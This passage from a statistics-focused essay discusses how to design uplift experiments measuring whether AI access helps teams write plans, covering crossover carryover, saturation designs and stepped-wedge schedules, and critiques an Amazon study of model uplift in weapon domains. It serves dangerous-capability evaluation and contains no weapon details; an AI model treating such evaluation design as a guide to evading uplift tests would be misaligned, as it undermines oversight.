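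Even with 550 proposals, the experiment can't rule out that AI helps individuals and pairs equally. The effect of AI was significant for individuals and not for pairs, but that doesn't show the effects differ. The interaction, which measures the difference between them, was about −0.23 standard deviations, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.55 to +0.10.

The pattern also depends on which outcome is measured. AI raised the share of proposals in the top tenth by 1.9 percentage points for individuals and 5.5 points for pairs, so the estimated interaction was positive but again imprecise. If the concern is a few exceptionally good plans, the interaction estimated from average quality could have the wrong sign.

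Everyone given AI in the experiment also had an hour of training in how to prompt it, so the measured effect of AI includes the effect of that training. When one member of a pair did not attend, the researchers moved the other to an individual condition, which makes the comparison between individuals and pairs a little less reliable than the comparison between people with and without AI. Such moves would be harder to manage in a six-week exercise, where a partner might leave in week four.

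In Huang and colleagues' experiment with three-person teams, four of the five conditions also form a 2×2 design. Average creativity scores were 4.39 with no AI, 4.88 with AI only while teams searched for ideas, 4.52 with AI only while they selected and developed them, and 4.87 with AI throughout. These averages give a main effect of 0.42 points for access during the search stage and 0.06 points for access during the selection stage. The interaction is about −0.14 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 29 or 30 teams per condition.

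### From a few hours to six weeks

These experiments show that researchers can cross two factors in group work and still get usable main effects. They are less useful for predicting the effects that a six-week study would find. The wargame took about three hours, whereas members of a planning team might work for 80 hours. As in a planning exercise, groups discussed a scenario and wrote a plan, but the researchers measured what teams chose to do, not how good their plans were. The Procter & Gamble experiment did measure quality, but its researchers concede that one-day virtual work doesn't capture longer coordination problems or repeated rounds of rework.

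Interactions may be especially sensitive to how long the exercise lasts. In a one-day exercise, an hour of AI training is a large part of someone's experience with the tool. Over six weeks, untrained teams may teach themselves most of what the training covers, and the gap between trained and untrained teams could close. Expertise might matter more over time, if experts keep noticing errors that other teams build into their plans. Scores for earlier drafts could show either pattern.

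### Several scenarios instead of one

Researchers can also treat the scenario as a factor. A study with one scenario shows whether AI helped with that scenario, and the result may depend on its details. Varying such conditions gives a conclusion a "wider inductive basis", which Fisher considered the most important advantage of factorial experiments.

With four scenarios, the main effect still compares 12 teams with 12, so researchers can estimate AI's average effect across the scenarios without adding teams. But each scenario has only three teams per arm, so they can learn very little about AI's effect in any one scenario. Even if removing the differences between scenarios lowered the standard deviation from 0.9 to about 0.73 points, the 95% confidence interval for a single scenario would extend about 1.3 points either side of the estimate.

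RAND's results show how misleading such small comparisons could be. In its four scenarios, the teams with a model scored 0.79 points lower, 0.15 lower, 0.77 lower and 0.81 higher than the internet-only team. These figures are weak evidence that AI helped only in the fourth scenario, because each depends on just three teams. Differences between teams would produce that much variation even if AI had the same effect in every scenario.

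How many scenarios to use depends on how far the claim should reach. Suppose AI's true effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and researchers want to estimate its average over all scenarios of a similar kind. If they pick S scenarios at random and divide 24 teams among them, the standard error is approximately:

√(0.37² + 0.5²/S)

| Scenarios | Teams per scenario in each arm | Standard error for similar scenarios in general (points) |
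|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.40 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few scenarios. Each new one takes time to write and gives the judges another kind of plan to score consistently, so four is a reasonable number for 24 teams. Researchers choose scenarios deliberately, so the formula is only a guide to how well the results would apply to other scenarios.

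To learn whether AI's effect differs between two scenarios, researchers could have each team write a plan for both. Each team would still work either with or without AI throughout, so only the scenario would vary within a team. Statisticians call this a split-plot design, and *Reconciling design-based and model-based causal inferences for split-plot experiments* (2021) explains how to estimate main effects and interactions from it. Comparing each team's two scores cancels out much of the difference between strong and weak teams. If those scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the interaction falls from 0.73 points with one scenario per team to 0.37 with both.

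The drawback is that each team has to write two plans, which means either twice the work or three weeks for each plan. The order of the plans should also be random. Schneider and colleagues always put the milder scenario first, and the share of teams placing nuclear forces on alert rose from 33% in the first scenario to 81% in the second. The more serious crisis probably caused most of that rise, but the design can't separate its effect from the effect of having already played once.

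### Running only some of the combinations

Each additional two-level factor doubles the number of combinations, so three factors make eight and six make 64. A fractional factorial design uses a carefully chosen subset. ENACT, an experiment on feedback to hospital staff described by Walwyn and colleagues, tested six changes on 638 people. The researchers used only 32 of the 64 combinations for logistical reasons and accepted that they could not separate some of the more complicated interactions from one another.

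Running only some of the combinations can make the effect of AI access hard to separate from the effects of the other factors. This could happen if researchers tested AI access, training in planning, and having a biologist on the team, but ran only four of the eight combinations, with six teams in each.

| AI | Training | Biologist | Average score if AI has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | 4 |
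| No | No | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | No | No | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

In this invented example, AI has no effect. Training and a biologist also have no effect separately, but together they add a point. The teams with AI average 4.5 and the teams without it average 4.0, so AI appears to add half a point. Statisticians say that the effect of AI is aliased with the interaction between training and expertise. Researchers can't separate the two using these four combinations, however many teams they recruit.

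Running half the combinations also doesn't estimate the main effects more precisely, because either version compares 12 teams with AI to 12 without. It does give the organizers fewer conditions to manage. But the running example has enough teams to put three in each of the eight combinations, so a fractional design would add this ambiguity for very little benefit.

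## Having each team plan both with and without AI

In a split-plot study, each team has AI for both of its plans or for neither. In a crossover design, each team makes one plan with AI and one without, in random order, so differences in team strength largely cancel out of the estimated effect of AI. Medical researchers often test two drugs on the same patients this way. The method relies on the first treatment wearing off before the second begins, but a team may keep much of what it learned from an AI system.

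### How order and scenario effects cancel

A team can't usefully plan for the same scenario twice, because it would reuse its first plan. The running example therefore needs two scenarios, A and B, as well as two orders of access, which makes four groups of six teams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team's first plan would score 4.0 on scenario A without AI. Suppose also that AI access adds 0.7 points, practice adds 0.5 points to a team's second plan, and scenario B is easier, which adds 0.3 points.

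| Group | First plan | Second plan | Score with AI minus score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scenario A with AI: 4.7 | Scenario B without AI: 4.8 | −0.1 |
| 2 | Scenario B with AI: 5.0 | Scenario A without AI: 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Scenario A without AI: 4.0 | Scenario B with AI: 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Scenario B without AI: 4.3 | Scenario A with AI: 5.2 | 0.9 |

None of the four differences equals the true effect of 0.7, but their average does. If δ is the effect of AI, p the effect of practice and s the effect of the easier scenario, the differences are δ − p − s, δ − p + s, δ + p + s and δ + p − s, so p and s cancel in the average. Statisticians call p a period effect. It could be negative, for example if teams were tired by the time they wrote their second plan.

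Researchers could run only groups 1 and 3, so that every team starts with scenario A. *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) used this arrangement in two experiments, giving everyone the same task first. The treatment estimate is still fair because p and s cancel, but researchers can't tell whether second plans were better because of practice or because of the scenario. Running only groups 1 and 4 would be a serious mistake, since every AI plan would be for scenario A.

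A team's score on its first plan also must not depend on whether it expects to have AI for the second. Jiang and Ding (2025), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, call this assumption "no anticipation". A team that knows it will get AI for its second plan might put less effort into the first. Organizers can reduce this risk by waiting until each plan begins to tell the team whether it will have AI.

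### How much precision the design adds

Let σ² be the variance of plan scores between teams, and let r be the correlation between a team's two scores once the effects of AI, order and scenario are removed. The difference between a team's two scores has this variance:

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

Averaging the differences over K teams gives a variance of 2σ²(1 − r)/K. In a parallel-arm study, each arm has K/2 teams, so the variance of the difference between arms is σ²/(K/2) + σ²/(K/2), or 4σ²/K. The crossover's variance is (1 − r)/2 times as large. The division by 2 comes from every team contributing a score to both conditions, and the 1 − r comes from differences between teams canceling out.

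The table applies this to 24 teams with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

| Design | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | Parallel-arm teams needed for the same standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel arms | 0.37 | 1.08 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Crossover, r = 0 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 48 |
| Crossover, r = 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.7 | 69 |
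| Crossover, r = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 96 |
| Crossover, r = 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 160 |

If r is 0.5, the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.7 points rises from less than 50% to about 95%. But r could easily be lower, since team performance isn't always stable and the two plans are for different scenarios.

Medical researchers have studied the same design with hospitals or wards in place of teams. Giraudeau, Ravaud and Donner (2008), in *Sample size calculation for cluster randomized cross-over trials*, derived a formula that uses two correlations. One, ρ, is the ICC within a single period, and the other, η, is the correlation between people in the same cluster but different periods. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, explain how these two correlations determine the sample size. With m people per cluster in each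 period, the design effect is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη

A team produces one plan per period, so m is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − η, the 1 − r derived above. The full formula applies to individual outcomes, such as a test that each member takes alone after each plan. With three members, a ρ of 0.3 and an η of 0.24, the design effect is 0.88, compared with 1.6 for parallel arms. The 144 test results in the crossover would count as about 164 independent ones, while the 72 in the parallel study would count as 45. The formula assumes different people in each period. Rutterford and colleagues note that using the same people makes the design even more efficient, because differences between individuals also cancel. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT guidelines, recommends that researchers state whether the people in each period are the same.

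Overestimating η can leave a study much too small. Arnup and colleagues planned a hypothetical trial to shorten stays in intensive care. A one-year parallel trial needed 196 intensive care units, while a two-year crossover needed 27 if η was 0.032. If η was 0.010, the crossover needed 77 units, more than twice as many as Australia and New Zealand have of the relevant type. For planning teams, an r of about 0.3 is again a prudent assumption.

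### Twice the time or half the weeks

If teams get six weeks for each of their two plans, the exercise lasts 12 weeks and takes 864 person-weeks instead of 432. With the same number of person-weeks, researchers could run 48 teams in parallel arms and detect an effect of about 0.83 standard deviations, so the crossover's 0.6 should be compared with 0.83, not 1.2. At an r of 0.21, the correlation between the business teams' first and last performance, the crossover's smallest detectable effect would be 0.75, only slightly better than 0.83. The crossover would still need 72 fewer people, although more teams would probably break up over 12 weeks than over six.

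Researchers can instead keep the exercise at six weeks and give teams three weeks per plan. With an r of 0.5, this design is more sensitive than the parallel study if AI's effect on a three-week plan is more than half its effect on a six-week plan, assuming that scores vary equally in both. But it estimates AI's effect over three weeks, which may differ from its effect over six.

### What teams keep after losing AI

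Carryover occurs when the effect of an earlier condition lasts into a later period. A team that has AI for its first plan may learn facts, search methods or ways of organizing a plan that also improve its second. It may also get used to asking the AI and put less effort into finding things out itself. Using a different scenario for each plan prevents the team from copying its first plan, but it doesn't remove general knowledge or habits.

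Let c be the number of points that earlier AI access adds to a team's second plan. For teams that had AI first, the score with AI minus the score without it becomes δ − p − c. For the other teams it is still δ + p. The average is therefore δ − c/2. If AI adds 0.7 points and c is 0.4, the study will estimate an effect of 0.5. If c is −0.4, because teams have come to depend on the AI, the study will estimate 0.9.

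Planning without AI can also produce carryover. A team that spends six weeks checking sources by hand may become better at spotting the AI's errors, which would inflate the estimate. Carryover biases the estimate only if it differs between the two orders. If both orders improve the second plan equally, the improvement is part of the period effect and cancels.

Experiments on individuals don't settle which direction is more likely. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the next three problems, those people solved 57%, compared with 74% for people who had never had the assistant. This experiment probably overstated the harm, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants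 could pass that test with AI. When the researchers repeated the experiment using a screening test taken beforehand, people who had used the assistant solved 71%, compared with 77% for those who hadn't.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. This evidence is weaker because people chose whether to ask, and those who struggled may have asked more often.

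In another randomized experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), part of the gain from AI lasted after participants lost access, with no sign of harm. Participants with less education did modestly better on follow-up questions if they had used AI earlier. Those questions were about the task they had just completed, so the result is a poor guide to performance on a new scenario. Liu and colleagues' participants used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes. Six weeks of AI use could leave a team both more knowledgeable and more dependent, so researchers can't assume that it helps or hurts later work without AI and correct for that effect.

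Drug trials reduce carryover with a washout, a pause long enough for the first drug to leave the body. The noise experiments included a 30-minute washout, which is sensible because distraction from noise probably fades quickly. But knowledge lasts much longer. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that a washout in their field would often require people to unlearn a technique. They reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found that only about 3% included carryover in the statistical model, although all 67 came from papers that cited guidelines on how to model it. The median experiment had 21 participants.

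### Why a test for carryover doesn't solve the problem

In what statisticians call the two-stage procedure, researchers test for carryover and then choose the analysis. If the test finds none, they use both plans, and if it finds some, they use only the first plans, which no earlier condition can have affected. The statistician Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the procedure's confidence intervals can contain the true effect far less often than they should, and Kabaila and Giri (2008), in *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial*, report that statisticians now widely accept his conclusion. Some researchers still use the procedure, and Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, urged them to stop.

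One problem is that the test misses most carryover. To estimate c, researchers add up each team's two scores and compare the totals of teams that had AI first with those of teams that had it second. The effects of AI, practice and scenario are the same in both totals, but the differences between strong and weak teams no longer cancel. The variance of the estimate is 8σ²(1 + r)/K, which gives a standard error of 0.64 points in the running example with r at 0.5. The study could reliably detect carryover only if it were about 1.9 points or more. A carryover of 1 point would bias the estimated effect of AI by half a point, yet the test would detect it only about a third of the time.

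The carryover test also tends to make researchers drop the crossover analysis just when the alternative is misleading. Suppose there is no carryover, but most of the strong teams happen to get AI first. Their high totals may make the carryover test significant. The researchers then compare only the first plans, where the same strong teams make AI look better than it is. Kabaila and Giri give the correlation between the carryover estimate and the first-plan estimate as √((1 + r)/2), or 0.87 when r is 0.5. If AI has no effect and there is no carryover, about half of the first-plan comparisons made after a significant carryover test will be falsely significant.

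These two problems make the reported uncertainty much too small. With a carryover of 1 point in the running example, a nominal 95% confidence interval from the two-stage procedure would contain the true effect only about half the time.

Researchers can avoid the procedure by deciding in advance to use only the first plans, but then they lose the crossover's added precision. The standard error goes back to 0.37 points and the minimum detectable effect to 1.2 standard deviations. If teams had three weeks per plan, the result is an ordinary parallel-arm study of three-week plans. More elaborate models don't avoid this loss. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* reports simulations in which a model that allowed for carryover had no more power than a simple test of the first-period results.

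Jiang and Ding prove that this limit comes from the design. If carryover is possible and every unit switches condition, the first-period comparison is the only unbiased estimate of a treatment effect. They also show that adding units that stay in the same condition makes the other effects estimable. In the running example, six teams would have AI for both plans, six would have it for neither, six would lose it and six would gain it. Comparing the second plans of the teams that lost AI with those of the teams that never had it would estimate the carryover into plans written without AI. But with six teams in each group, that difference has a standard error of 0.52 points, so 24 teams are still too few to measure carryover well.

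A small bias can be worth accepting for a large gain in precision. With 24 teams and an r of 0.5, the crossover estimate would typically be closer to the truth than the first-plan estimate unless carryover exceeded about 0.6 points in either direction. That threshold falls to about 0.4 points if the crossover is compared with a parallel-arm design of 48 teams, which uses the same number of person-weeks. But even with a carryover of 0.4 points, the crossover's 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only about 80% of the time.

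Kabaila and Giri constructed a confidence interval that stays valid under any amount of carryover and becomes shorter when the data suggest there is little. They required that it not be much longer than the first-period interval when carryover was not small. Under that condition, in large samples, a parallel-arm trial with the same number of measurements gave shorter intervals for every value of r up to about 0.92. Researchers have good reason to expect some carryover when teams spend weeks planning with and without AI, so using more teams in parallel arms is the safer choice if they can recruit them.

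A crossover is more promising for comparing two versions of a model than for comparing AI with no AI. Teams would have AI for both plans, so they would gain general knowledge and habits whichever version they used first, and much of the carryover would cancel. The carryover is less likely to cancel if one version is far more helpful, as could happen when comparing a model with and without safeguards.

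### Amazon's two-day study

Gupta and colleagues' study of an unreleased Amazon model had some features of a crossover. Its 527 participants worked under one of three schedules in each of four weapon domains.

| Group | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan without the model | Revised it with the model | 178 |
| B | Wrote a plan without the model | Did not take part | 178 |
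| C | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part | 175 |

(The group sizes in the published results add up to 531, four more than the stated total.)

Gupta and colleagues call the participants "red teams", but each team appears to have been one person, since they report 527 participants and 527 red teams and had each participant write in the first person. The study therefore measured how the model affected people planning alone, and its sample size isn't comparable to 527 groups.

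It is also unclear whether the assignment was random. A table comparing the study with earlier ones lists it as a randomized controlled trial, but the method description mentions only that the researchers assigned people to groups and tried to balance their experience with language models. Balancing one characteristic by judgment can leave the groups different in others, such as motivation or free time. For example, people with more free time might have been easier to place in group A, which had to attend twice.

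At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan blind. Gupta and colleagues brought in another expert when scores differed too much, then averaged the ratings for each plan. To measure "generative" uplift, they compared group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B, using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of scores in separate groups. To measure "revisionist" uplift, they compared group A's revised plans with the same people's original plans, using a signed-rank test for paired scores. They corrected both tests for multiple comparisons.

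A domain counted as having material uplift if at least one measure rose significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, in both comparisons. Only the radiological domain met this standard; the biological, nuclear and chemical domains did not. In the chemical domain, operational ratings improved after revision, but there was no technical uplift. Gupta and colleagues then changed the model's training and content filters, and they report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

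If the assignment was random, the generative comparison is a fair, ordinary parallel-arm comparison. The revisionist comparison is much weaker because everyone in it worked in the same order. The lecture notes *Chapter 12 Crossover trials* explain that nobody can then separate the effect of the treatment from that of the period. Group A had four more hours, a second look at its plans and access to the model, and any of these could have improved the scores. Blind scoring doesn't solve this problem because the extra work may have actually improved the plans.

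Because both comparisons had to pass, extra time alone could not have produced a finding of material uplift; the model also had to improve the plans that people wrote from scratch. But the extra time probably made the revisionist part of the test too easy to pass. It also complicates the finding that, in at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues take this as confirmation that creating and refining a plan are different abilities. If scores fell in the generative comparison and rose in the revisionist one, a model that helped with neither task could have produced the same pattern, provided that it hindered people on the first day and the extra hours outweighed any hindrance on the second.

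Gupta and colleagues had no group that planned without the model on the first day and revised without it on the second. Suppose, with invented scores, that plans improved from 4.0 to 5.0 when people revised them with the model and from 4.0 to 4.6 when people revised them without it. The model would then account for only 0.4 points of the 1.0-point improvement. Gupta and colleagues could have created the missing group without recruiting anyone else, by bringing group B back for four hours without the model. It would have been better still to randomly choose, at the end of the first day, which of the 356 people in groups A and B would get the model on the second.

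The same fix works for teams. All 24 could write a first plan without AI, then a random half would get AI for the second. No team would lose access, so knowledge gained from AI could not affect the comparison plans. With an r of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.32 points, the same as with an equally predictive practice task. That is much less precise than a crossover without carryover, but the estimate doesn't depend on teams forgetting what they learned.

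## Giving AI access to some members, or from a later week

In the designs described so far, either every member of a team has AI for the whole plan or no one does. In a real group, only one member might have an account, or the group might start using AI when its plan is half written. Researchers can study these situations by randomizing how many members get access, or the week in which access begins.

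### Drawing a number, then drawing the members

In two-stage randomization, researchers first randomly assign each team a saturation, the share of its members who will have AI, and then randomly choose which members get it. In the running example, six teams would have no members with access, six would have one, six would have two and six would have all three, so 36 of the 72 participants would have AI.

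*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, used this method with villages in place of teams and households in place of members. Its researchers assumed that households could affect others in the same village but not in other villages, and that only the share of treated households mattered, not which ones. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* explains that without the assumption about shares, there are so many separate spillover effects that estimating any of them without bias is difficult.

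For Ana, the assumption means that the number of teammates with AI matters, but not whether Ben or Carla has it. This is doubtful if Ben is the biologist and Carla is the strategist. Drawing the members at random still gives a meaningful average over the roles, but that average is specific to random assignment. As *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) points out, the overall effect on a group is defined only relative to an assignment rule. A real group with one account would probably give it to whoever could use it best, and might gain more than a team whose account went to a random member.

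### Direct, spillover, total and overall effects

Suppose each member takes a test alone after six weeks. Let Y(1, k) be the average score of members with AI in teams where k members have it, and Y(0, k) the average score of their teammates without it. The statisticians Hudgens and Halloran defined four effects for such designs in 2008, and Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, adapted them for the regression models that economists use. For a team of three, they are:

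direct effect = Y(1, k) − Y(0, k)

spillover effect = Y(0, k) − Y(0, 0)

total effect = Y(1, k) − Y(0, 0)

overall effect = (k/3) × total effect + (1 − k/3) × spillover effect

The total effect is the direct effect plus the spillover effect, and it applies to a member who has access. The overall effect is the change in the average score of the whole team. (Baird and colleagues call it the "total causal effect", which is easy to confuse with the total effect.)

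The table works through these definitions with invented test scores.

| Members with AI | Average with AI | Average without AI | Direct | Spillover | Total | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 61 | 58 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 62 | – | – | – | 12 | 12 |

As more members get AI, the direct effect shrinks from 6 points to 3, because the member still without AI learns more from the others. Baird and colleagues describe deworming as an extreme case of this pattern. Treated people soon catch worms again from untreated neighbors, so the two groups in the same village end up about equally infected, even though treating nearly everyone can work very well.

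Spillover can also be negative. Baird and colleagues give the example of job training that helps trained people take jobs from untrained ones without creating new jobs. Comparing trained and untrained people in the same town would then show a benefit, even though the overall effect is zero. In a planning team, the member with AI might take over most of the reading, and the other two might then score lower on tests than if nobody had AI.

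### How well 24 teams can measure spillover

If the test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and an ICC of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the between-team variance is 30 and the within-team variance is 70. To estimate spillover in teams with one account, researchers compare the two members without AI in each of six teams with all three members of the six teams that have no AI. The variance of that difference is:

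(30 + 70/2)/6 + (30 + 70/3)/6 = 19.7

The standard error is therefore 4.4 points, and the smallest spillover the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 13 points. Detecting the 4-point spillover in the table would take about 230 teams.

Using fewer saturations makes the estimates more precise. With 12 teams that have one account and 12 that have none, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the minimum detectable effect to about 9. Baird and colleagues prove that if outcomes within groups are correlated, a single partial saturation plus an untreated group gives the most precise estimates of average treatment and spillover effects. In their example of 100 groups of 10 people with an ICC of 0.1, the standard error of the effect on treated people is 0.087 standard deviations when researchers treat whole groups or none, 0.097 when they treat half of each treated group, and 0.113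 when they use five saturations from zero to 100%.

The design is also less precise than it could be if there is no spillover, and *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) analyzes this loss. In the running example, only the 12 teams with one or two accounts contribute to a comparison between teammates, which has a standard error of 3.0 points. If researchers knew that teammates did not affect each other, they could give one or two accounts to each of the 24 teams and reduce the standard error to 2.1 points, but that would be a strange assumption for a planning team.

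### When the team has only one score

When the outcome is a shared plan, all teammates get the same score, so the direct effect is always zero, whatever the AI contributed. The spillover, total and overall effects all equal S(k) − S(0), where S(k) is the average plan score of teams in which k members have AI.

Researchers can still learn how the plan score changes with the number of accounts. The simplest method is to fit a straight line through the scores of the 24 teams. With six teams at each level, the number of accounts has an average of 1.5, and the squared distances from it add up to:

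6 × (1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 30

The standard error of the slope is the standard deviation between teams divided by √30, or 0.18 standard deviations per account. The standard error for the effect of going from zero to three accounts is three times as large, at 0.55 standard deviations or 0.49 points. The minimum detectable effect over that range is about 1.6 standard deviations, or 1.4 points, compared with 1.2 standard deviations when 12 teams have full access and 12 have none. The design with varying numbers of accounts would need about 43 teams to match that precision.

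The line also assumes that each account adds the same amount. The table shows two invented cases in which it doesn't.

| | No accounts | One | Two | Three | Slope of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account is nearly enough | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.32 |
| All three members need one | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.30 |

The two lines are almost identical, but a single account adds 0.8 points in one case and nothing in the other. A company that wants to know whether limiting groups to one account would reduce the risk needs to tell these cases apart. With six teams per level, a test for curvature would have at most about a one-in-four chance of detecting either pattern.

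A study for that company should therefore compare 12 teams that have one account each with 12 that have none. The standard error is 0.37 points, the same as for any comparison of two groups of 12 teams, and the result doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Using four saturations makes sense with a hundred or more teams, or when researchers have a separate outcome for each person and want to study how people share what they learn.

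### Which member has the account

If each team has a strategist, a biologist and a language model specialist, the effect of one account may depend on who holds it. In the four-saturation design, only six teams have exactly one account, so each role holds it in two teams. The estimated difference between two roles then has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the comparison can detect only very large differences.

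Researchers can do better with a factorial design that treats each role's access as a separate factor. The three roles give eight patterns of access, with three teams assigned to each, and the estimated main effect of each role's access has a standard error of 0.37 points.

These main effects can mislead if accounts substitute for each other. Suppose any single account raises the plan score by 0.8 points and further accounts add nothing. The biologist's account then matters only when neither teammate has one, which is one of the two teammates' four possible access patterns. The main effect of each role's access would be 0.2 points, and all three roles would look unimportant.

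Whatever the design, a member without an account can still ask a teammate to type in a question. Researchers should allow this if they are measuring what one account does for a team, since a real group would do it. If they want to know what a particular role does with AI, they have to forbid such requests and check the logs.

### Workplaces where only some colleagues had AI

Companies often begin with a limited number of licenses, so large workplace experiments have given AI access to only some workers. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into their email, meeting and document software. The median worker had only one close coworker who had it.

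Workers who received a license spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from an average of 11.7 hours. The tool saved about 3.6 hours a week for those who used it in at least half of the weeks. Time in meetings did not change significantly, although more people used the tool for meetings than for anything else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers could change how they handled email on their own, but could not shorten a meeting unless their colleagues agreed, most of whom lacked the tool.

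If that explanation is right, the effect should be larger where more colleagues have access, so the researchers split the workers into two groups at the median share of close coworkers with a license, which was 11.9%.

| Change caused by a license | Fewer coworkers with access | More coworkers with access |
|---|---|---|
| Email time per week | −1.2 hours | −1.4 hours |
| Meeting time per week | +0.13 hours | +0.03 hours |
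| Time to complete a shared document | −18 hours | −54 hours |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. If we treat the groups as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 36-hour gap for shared documents runs from about 96 hours in favor of workers who had more coworkers with access to 23 hours against them. Even in the group with more such coworkers, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average, and Dillon and colleagues say that they may have been unable to detect team-level effects. The share of coworkers with access was also not random, so a real difference could have come from the kind of work these people did.

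The main lesson for a planning exercise is that comparing workers who have a license with colleagues who don't estimates something close to a direct effect at low saturation, not the effect of a whole team having the tool and reorganizing its work around it. The outcomes were also mostly measures of time, which are a poor guide to the quality of a plan.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a health-care experiment, tested for spillover more directly. It gave some patients access to a chatbot. Among patients without access, it then compared those whose physician also saw chatbot users to those whose physician saw none. This comparison corresponds to the spillover effect, Y(0, k) − Y(0, 0). It found no sign that physicians changed how they treated patients without access. But those patients were linked only through a shared physician, while members of a planning team talk to each other for weeks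 about the same document, so this result is little reason to expect no spillover between teammates.

### Starting in different weeks

Companies also tend to give everyone AI eventually. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese technology company Alibaba in which some of 5,940 customer service agents had an AI assistant for four weeks. The company launched the assistant for all agents the day after the trial ended. An organization already planning a rollout can learn from it by randomizing the order in which people get access.

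This is a stepped-wedge design, in which every group starts without the treatment and switches to it at a randomly assigned time. Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out the standard analysis. Their example was a program to treat the sexual partners of infected patients, which Washington State planned to introduce in 24 county health districts, six at a time. The 24 teams in the running example could follow a similar schedule, with judges scoring every team's draft each week.

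| Teams | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| 7–12 | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| 13–18 | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| 19–24 | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |

Both AI access and the work that has gone into each plan increase from left to right. Suppose AI has no effect and the average draft improves from 2.0 in week 1 to 2.6, 3.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.0 in the weeks that follow. If researchers compare each team's drafts with AI to its own earlier drafts, AI will appear to add 1.3 points.

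Hussey and Hughes avoid this error by including the time period in the model. For team i in week j, the score is:

score = overall average + team effect(i) + week effect(j) + θ × access(i, j) + error

Access is 1 if the team has AI that week and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the effect of AI. The week effects absorb the improvement that all teams would make anyway, so θ is identified by the difference between teams with and without AI in the same week, and by how that difference changes as more teams switch. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* (Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, 2017) reports that a significant number of published trials had major flaws, such as failing to adjust for trends over time.

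If a team's scores in any two weeks have a correlation of 0.5, Hussey and Hughes's variance formula gives a standard error of 0.19 points for the schedule above, about half that of the parallel-arm study. However, four judges would have to give 576 ratings instead of 96. Using the same correlation for every pair of weeks is also too simple, because a draft will resemble last week's draft more than one from a month earlier. The most serious problem is that the formula assumes AI has its full effect within a week and that the effect then stays the same.

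### Why weeks of exposure matter

Teams build their plans over several weeks, so in a team's first week with AI, most of its draft was written before it had access. Members may also need time to learn what the model is good at. The effect therefore probably depends on exposure time, the number of weeks since the team gained access.

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out what the constant-effect analysis estimates in that case. If δ(s) is the true effect after s weeks of access, the estimate is on average a weighted sum:

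w(1) × δ(1) + w(2) × δ(2) + w(3) × δ(3) + …

The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative. The table shows the weights for the running example's schedule, again with a correlation of 0.5 between weeks, and the results of applying them to two invented patterns.

| Weeks of access | Weight | Effect that grows (points) | Effect that fades (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
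| 3 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −0.16 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −0.12 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| True average | | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Constant-effect estimate | | −0.2 | 1.1 |

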